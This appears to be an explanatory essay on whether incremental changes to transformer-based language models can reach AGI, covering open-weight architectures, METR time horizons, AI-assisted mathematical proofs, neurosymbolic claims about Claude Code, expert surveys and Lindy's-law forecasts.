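The companies with the best AI models don't publish their architectures, so Anthropic or OpenAI could in principle have replaced the transformer without telling anyone. But several other developers publish their models' weights and explain how they built the models. The best of these open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading products, so they show what known designs can do.

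### What has changed since 2017

The best open-weight model in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It builds on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). K3 is about 13,000 times larger than the largest model in the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, which had 213 million. The table compares that original transformer with designs from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models).

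| Part | 2017 transformer | Open-weight models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward networks | One per layer, which processes every token | Many per layer, of which each token uses a few (mixture of experts) |
| Attention | Compares all the tokens | Compares selected tokens (DeepSeek), or alternates with recurrent layers (Kimi, Qwen) |
| Position | A fixed pattern of numbers added to each token's vector | Usually a rotation of the queries and keys |
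| Training | One stage, on translated sentences | Pretraining, fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning |

In a mixture of experts, a small router scores the layer's feed-forward networks, or experts, for each token. The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ g(i) E(i)(x)

Here x is the token's vector, E(i) is expert i, and g(i) is the weight the router gives it. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only about 55 billion for any one token. This lets a model store far more than it could if every token used all its parameters.

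Full attention takes a lot of compute on long texts, and K3.1 Pro accepts up to a million tokens. DeepSeek's sparse attention, introduced in 2025, has a scoring step that takes little compute and picks out about 2,000 earlier tokens, and the layer attends only to those. The alternative, linear attention, is a kind of recurrent layer. Siems and colleagues note that recent Qwen models use one form of it, Gated DeltaNet, and that Kimi models use another, KDA, so widely used products now contain the layers studied in the theorems about state tracking.

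Rotary position encoding rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position in the text. When the layer compares a query with a key, position affects the result only through the difference between their angles, which depends on how far apart they are.

According to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two months of silence from Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own design changes. These include KDA, a new type of expert layer, a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights), and "attention residuals". In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. With attention residuals, a layer can take a different amount from each earlier layer.

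None of these changes replaces the core of the system. The recurrent layers are the biggest departure, but such a hybrid, like Olmo Hybrid, is still an incremental change. The companies also use many of the same parts. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) surveys ten open-weight designs from January and February 2026 and refers readers to an earlier article for shared components such as mixture of experts.

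### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in days. It takes an open model's score on a combined index of tests and finds the first public closed model that scored at least as high. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo had 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

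So a network with a known design can do about as well on these tests as Fable 5.1, whatever Anthropic built it from. If the closed laboratories have a secret new paradigm, it has so far put them a few months ahead.

Other estimates of the gap are somewhat larger. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The gap also varies from month to month. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, the model was 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, the leader on another index (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index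 (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Raschka points out that the closed laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

A more serious objection is that open models may have learned from closed ones. American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling models such as Claude. Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 after the American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is some evidence for Moonshot's denial, though K3 could have learned from closed models before those defences were strengthened.

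Even if the accusation is true, the open models still show that known architectures are sufficient for these scores, because a network can't copy an ability that its design can't support. But copying could hide how the ability first arose. A closed laboratory might have needed an unknown training method to produce good reasoning, and others could then have imitated that reasoning with few resources.

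According to Maier, K3 and K3.1 Pro differ mainly in their training after pretraining, so comparing them gives some idea of what further training can add to an existing network. Moonshot used substantially more compute for reinforcement learning on K3.1 Pro and trained it on hundreds of kinds of task together. K3 was 95 days behind the closed models when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

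### How long a task models can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by the length of task they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time t, the curve has the form

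P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For a model with h = 27 hours and b = 1, the formula gives a 75% chance of success on a nine-hour task and 25% on an 81-hour task.

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated that the best models had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

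A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to each task, so the figure doesn't mean that a model can replace an experienced employee, who would already know the project, for 27 hours. METR's typical long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals another fault. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a long task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

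The results also bear on LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. If a model failed because of random slips, it would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at nearly every task of a given length. METR ran GPT-5 several times on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from particular tasks the model can't do, and length alone explains less of it than LeCun's formula suggests.

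The numbers are very uncertain. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Few of the tasks were that long, which is one reason METR has since added harder ones.

The trend in time horizons is more dependable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. Individual horizons could change by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,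 found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours.

### Work that is harder to score

METR's main tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks like these. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress came mostly in programming and mathematics, possibly because these fields also suit reinforcement learning.

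The November update included some tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

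Evidence from real workplaces also suggests that time horizons overstate what models can do on ordinary jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used models' scores on other tests to estimate their METR horizons, and compared the estimates with figures from OpenAI and Google about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that difference may come from the estimates, which are not METR measurements. But METR reports that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

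AI agents have improved rapidly at freelance work, from a very low level. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as product animations and architectural drawings. Human judges decide whether a client would find the agent's result at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

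Many of the failures in 2025 were basic. Agents delivered corrupt or empty files, left out parts of the work, or produced something too crude for a paying client. A model that opened its files and checked them against the brief could avoid some of these mistakes, and developers can train models to do that without changing the architecture. But the best model still fails on most projects. The index also can't show whether a model learns a client's taste over time, because each project is separate.

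### New results in mathematics and physics

Anthropic's solution of the invariant subspace problem in December 2026 is strong evidence against some critics' claim that language models can only rearrange what people have already written.

The problem is about operators, which move the points of a space as a matrix does. An invariant subspace is a flat slice through the origin, such as a line or plane, whose points stay within the slice when the operator moves them. The origin alone and the whole space are trivial cases and don't count. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions (at least two), every operator has an invariant subspace, because every matrix has an eigenvector, a direction along which it only stretches or rotates points. Mathematicians had long wondered whether the same is true in Hilbert space, which has infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles.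 There, the slice must also be closed, which means that it contains the limit of any converging sequence of its points.

In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed operators with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace in Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces in which angles need not be defined. An internal Claude model has now constructed such an operator in Hilbert space by linking together a series of blocks. In 2023, Enflo and another mathematician each posted a paper claiming the opposite, that every operator on Hilbert space has such a subspace. Claude therefore can't have taken the answer from established literature.

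*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the computer-readable proof from its source files and confirmed it with three independent proof checkers. The auditors also tested whether the formal statement expressed the real problem or an easier one. When they removed the requirement that the subspace be closed, the proof failed, as it should. Without that requirement, every operator T has an invariant subspace, made up of all finite combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on for any nonzero point x.

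Anthropic credits the argument to the model and says its researchers confirmed it and improved the presentation. The result shows that a current AI system can produce new knowledge. But the published proof doesn't show how many attempts the model needed or what software supported it, so it gives little evidence about which change made the result possible.

The origin of one physics result is better documented, because Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former physicist, set the problem publicly beforehand. Anthropic therefore couldn't simply have picked the result out from many attempts after seeing which one succeeded. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), a post on Anthropic's website, describes the challenge, which was to compute a nine-loop amplitude in a simplified theory of particle physics. An amplitude is a formula for how particles scatter, and each additional loop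 makes it more precise but takes far more work to compute. Von Hippel wanted a problem that was hard because of the amount of calculation, since it's difficult to say in advance how hard a new idea will be to find. Claude met the challenge about a month later.

### Whether the symbolic parts deserve the credit

Marcus applies the title of his article *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He argues that it is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. At the centre of its leaked source code he found print.ts, a 3,167-line "kernel" that consists largely of explicit IF-THEN rules, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. Marcus infers that Anthropic could not trust a language model alone to match patterns, and fell back on the methods of classical AI.

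Marcus is right that Claude Code combines a neural network with conventional software, and that the software is important. A model that runs a program gets an exact result, and one that runs a test suite gets a report of which changes failed. But the number of branches in a file shows only that the product contains a lot of conventional code, as most commercial software does, not how much of Claude Code's success that code explains.

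Developers had also been combining models with symbolic tools for years. In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT let a version of GPT-3 search the web and follow links. A commenter on Marcus's essay recalled that OpenAI used simple string matching to check GPT-3's output for harmful text. If such additions were enough, coding agents should have worked well much earlier.

It also matters which part makes the decisions. In the Tufts experiment that Marcus cites, a symbolic planner chose the robot's moves and neural networks carried them out. Marcus reports that this hybrid used almost a hundred times less energy than the purely neural controllers, which is a good reason to use a conventional algorithm when one exists. In Claude Code, by contrast, the language model decides which command to run, reads the result and chooses what to do next. The surrounding code passes messages, enforces permissions and runs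 the loop.

A better test keeps the model the same and changes the harness. METR (2026) did this with two models. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a very simple harness in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in METR's own Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and has the model choose among them. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

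Claude Code's elaborate rules therefore gave no measurable advantage over a simple loop on these tasks. METR cautions that Claude Code and Codex usually work with a person who checks on them, but worked alone here, and that its own adaptation of the two tools was still somewhat rough. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

METR's harnesses have stayed much the same, with most measurements using ReAct or Triframe, yet the time horizon has risen from under an hour to many hours. Better models must account for most of that increase, whether they improved through scale, reinforcement learning or better data.

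The harness can still matter. Two ordinary memory settings tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 because the standard software had been discarding the model's reasoning. A harness seems to make a large difference when it leaves the model without something it needs, and much less once the model has its tools and notes.

METR's experiment also can't show how models would do without any symbolic tools, since even ReAct lets them run code. In Marcus's favour, Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that gives models no external tools. This evidence is weak, because Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and it suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on that setting. But tools probably make some difference, because reinforcement learning has increasingly trained models to use them.

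Tools and better models probably depend on each other. A compiler helps little if the model can't interpret its error messages, and a model that writes good code still benefits from running it. Even on Marcus's account, Claude Code is an incremental change, because it keeps the language model.

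## Expert opinion and forecasts

Experiments and product records cover only what developers have already tried. Whether small changes will close the remaining gaps also depends on unpublished work and untested ideas, which researchers may know something about. But most surveys of researchers cover scaling or timelines, not small changes.

### What the surveys asked

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. This is the survey result closest to this dispute, and Fortune (2025) took it to mean that most academics in the field agree with LeCun.

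The AAAI (2025) survey received 475 responses, 67% from people working mainly in academia and 19% from corporate researchers. About a fifth of respondents were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems, so the 76% may describe only part of the sample. The results were published in March 2025, so respondents could have seen only the first reasoning models.

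The bigger problem is the question's wording. Someone who expects today's models to reach AGI once developers add continual learning and better memory could reasonably answer that scaling up current approaches won't work, and so could someone who thinks neural networks are a dead end. The 76% includes both, in unknown proportions. A defender of incremental progress can accept the result, since hardly anyone on that side now claims that more compute would be enough without any change in training.

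On another question in the survey, 61.8% of those who answered thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. This suggests that many expected a change as large as the one Marcus proposes. But it is hard to say what would make a system half symbolic, and a language model that writes and runs programs might already qualify.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the main 2026 survey on when AGI will arrive. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting events. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answered the survey between April 20 and May 11. Panel members estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. To qualify as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th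 percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive this century. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. After accounting for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the date by which it becomes more likely than not is probably in the late 2050s. These dates fit either decades of small improvements or a long wait for a breakthrough followed by quick success.

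Forecasts of when AI will surpass people depend heavily on how the question is asked. In October 2023, Katja Grace, Richard Korzekwa and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would become fully automatable by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, even though full automatability should follow soon after machines outperform people at every task.

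In the survey a year earlier, the forecast date for the first question was 2060. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so the researchers were probably reacting to the same public results as everyone else. To that extent, their forecasts add nothing to the direct evidence.

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who took an online forecasting survey the year before gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. This is a more demanding standard than the one in LEAP's question, but the date is 20 years earlier than LEAP's.

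### A forecast that turned on architecture

No AGI forecast has reached its target date, but events have already tested a narrower forecast. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Their median forecasts, made in August and September 2025, were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The reasons they gave concerned the current AI paradigm.

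Most experts who gave high figures thought incremental improvements to language models would be enough, especially with tools such as proof checkers. Those who gave low figures often said the current paradigm could not do it, and several called for "entirely new architectures", such as neurosymbolic systems. One expert quoted the president of the Clay Institute, which awards the prizes, as saying in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious on these problems.

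One of the seven was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Claude have since proved, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. A single success doesn't show that the experts' probabilities were bad, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Some forecasts were also low for other reasons, such as the two years that must pass before the institute can award a prize. But the proof is strong evidence against the claim that the problems were out of reach without a new architecture. A critic could defend that claim only by showing that Alpöge supplied the decisive ideas or that Anthropic has secretly replaced the transformer, and open-weight models' scores give little reason to suspect the second.

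The panel was also cautious about METR's time horizons. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected the longest task that a model could complete 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours. Participants in the AI Futures Project's survey did better, and their combined forecast of 2025 benchmark scores was about right.

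All these questions concern tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best. On continual learning, where feedback is much poorer, the clearest error was instead too optimistic. An Anthropic researcher predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution. A good record on benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence about the gaps that remain.

### What prominent researchers expect, and what they stand to gain

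Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is near the middle of the dispute. In a 2026 interview quoted by Transformer, he said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", but saw a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" were still missing. In January 2026 he told Big Technology that such breakthroughs might involve continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and better long-term reasoning and planning.

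Much of that list matches what Genewein and colleagues, at the same company, call evolutions of the current paradigm. Hassabis's figure therefore does not mean a 50% chance that incremental change will fail. A method that let a transformer store lessons from its work could be a big idea and still leave most of the system unchanged, as reasoning training did.

Sutskever's position also leaves the question open. In 2025 he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His dates place the first reasoning models in the age of scaling, even though they depended on a new kind of training. A return to research could produce another change of that size or a replacement for the transformer.

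LeCun is more definite. In February 2025 he said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. Like AAAI's question, that statement leaves open whether scaling combined with other improvements could succeed, but in his 2026 lecture at Brown he made clear that he doesn't expect improved LLMs to get there either. He is less pessimistic about dates. Sarma and colleagues cite an October 2024 post in which he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer.

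Marcus's most recent statements are easier to reconcile with incremental progress. In 2026 he and Belle called neurosymbolic AI the most promising path, and he counts Claude Code as an example of it. If he is right about Claude Code, companies could add the components he wants without giving up language models.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic is at the other end of the debate, and Sarma and colleagues use him as their example of a "scaling maximalist". In January 2026 Amodei predicted that within one to two years models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields. He expects models that are good at coding and research to help produce their successors. This mechanism doesn't require the architecture to stay the same, since the models might also find a better one.

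These forecasters all have something to gain from being believed. Fortune points out that predictions like Amodei's help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars companies are spending on computing hardware. The firms that spend the most are often the ones making the boldest forecasts, so the spending isn't independent evidence that the forecasts are right. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, one of the laboratories that benefit, although it also works on alternatives such as world models.

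Some critics also have a financial interest in the outcome. LeCun's AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion without any plans to generate revenue, and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence has raised a similar amount. Investors have little reason to back either company if ordinary language models will soon do everything. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, joked that within six months every company would call itself a world model "to raise funding". Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has more to offer investors if the next advance comes from research rather than from the biggest budget. Marcus has argued for hybrids for decades, and his reputation can bias his forecasts as much as money can.

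People inside the laboratories know things that outsiders don't, including which experiments failed. Their opinions are most useful when they name a specific obstacle, as Hassabis does, because others can then check whether it is overcome. Their overall probabilities are less useful because inside knowledge evidently doesn't settle the question. Sarma and colleagues observe that even coworkers who share a background and see the same evidence often disagree widely about timelines. A company's actions may be more informative than its leaders' statements. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures. The company must think a replacement for the transformer is worth looking for, though it may not think it needs one.

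### How long a new paradigm would take

In May 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten argued that AGI may not be far away even if language models are not enough and a new paradigm is needed. His estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has.

Suppose that the present is a random moment in the gap between the transformer and the next advance of the same size. If t years have passed and s years remain, the fraction of the gap that is over, t/(t + s), is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance of having to wait more than s further years is then

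P(wait > s) = t/(t + s)

The transformer is nine years old, so the formula gives a 50% chance that the next such advance is more than nine years away. For s = 3, the chance of a longer wait is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the advance comes within three years. In general, there is a 25% chance that it comes within t/3 years. Alexander makes this calculation for the transformer and for deep learning, which he dates to 2010. The table extends it to two other landmarks on his list.

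| Most recent advance of the required size | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The answer depends almost entirely on which row is used. Alexander chose the middle two because LeCun and Marcus usually blame the transformer, and because he expects AGI to use deep learning. That is a fair reading of LeCun, but a critic who wants to replace deep learning would have to use the last row. The next large advance may also not be the one AGI needs. Chain of thought greatly improved reasoning but did not help models retain what they learn, and a commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that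 continual learning needs its own architecture. If AGI requires two big ideas, one after the other, the wait will be longer.

Each row also uses a single number, the time since one event. As a rough check, if advances like the transformer arrived at random, once every nine years on average, the chance of one within three years would be 1 − e^(−3/9), or 28%, close to Alexander's figure. But the chance of waiting more than 27 years would be only 5%, compared with 25% under Lindy's law. The estimate is therefore fairly robust to the choice of formula in the near term but not in the long term.

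History doesn't help much in choosing between them. In 1977, ten years after multi-layer networks, Lindy's law would have implied even odds of a comparable advance by 1987. Alexander dates that advance, deep learning, to 2010. The law implied a 23% chance of a wait at least that long, so the delay doesn't refute it, but anyone who had planned around the median would have been 23 years early.

Alexander expects the next wait to be shorter than the law implies, because the field has far more researchers and AI will soon add to their number. However, he says the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. If so, much of the extra effort goes into improving the present approach, and the timing of a new paradigm depends on when scaling stalls. He thinks the laboratories would then try the proposals they already have and within months find one that works, which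 assumes that one of those proposals is good enough.

Last, he assumes that a new method could use existing computers almost immediately. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he attributes most of that time to scaling up, which companies have now done. His assumption is plausible for a method that builds on existing models. DeepSeek released its reasoning model months after OpenAI's first one, partly because it could start from a base model it had already trained.

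A method that replaces more of the system would probably take longer. Nonlinear recurrent networks can't process a text in parallel, so they would make poor use of today's chips. World models need video of everyday tasks, which is much scarcer than text. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". Developers would also have to learn how to train the new system well. They followed wasteful advice for transformers until 2022 on how to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text.

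Genewein and colleagues call forecasts beyond a paradigm shift "quite vacuous", because nobody can say how much energy, compute and data the new method will need. Alexander's best guess is that progress would resume where language models stopped and continue at the same rate. But the transformer's error fell faster with added compute than the LSTM's had, and another change of that size could alter the rate again.
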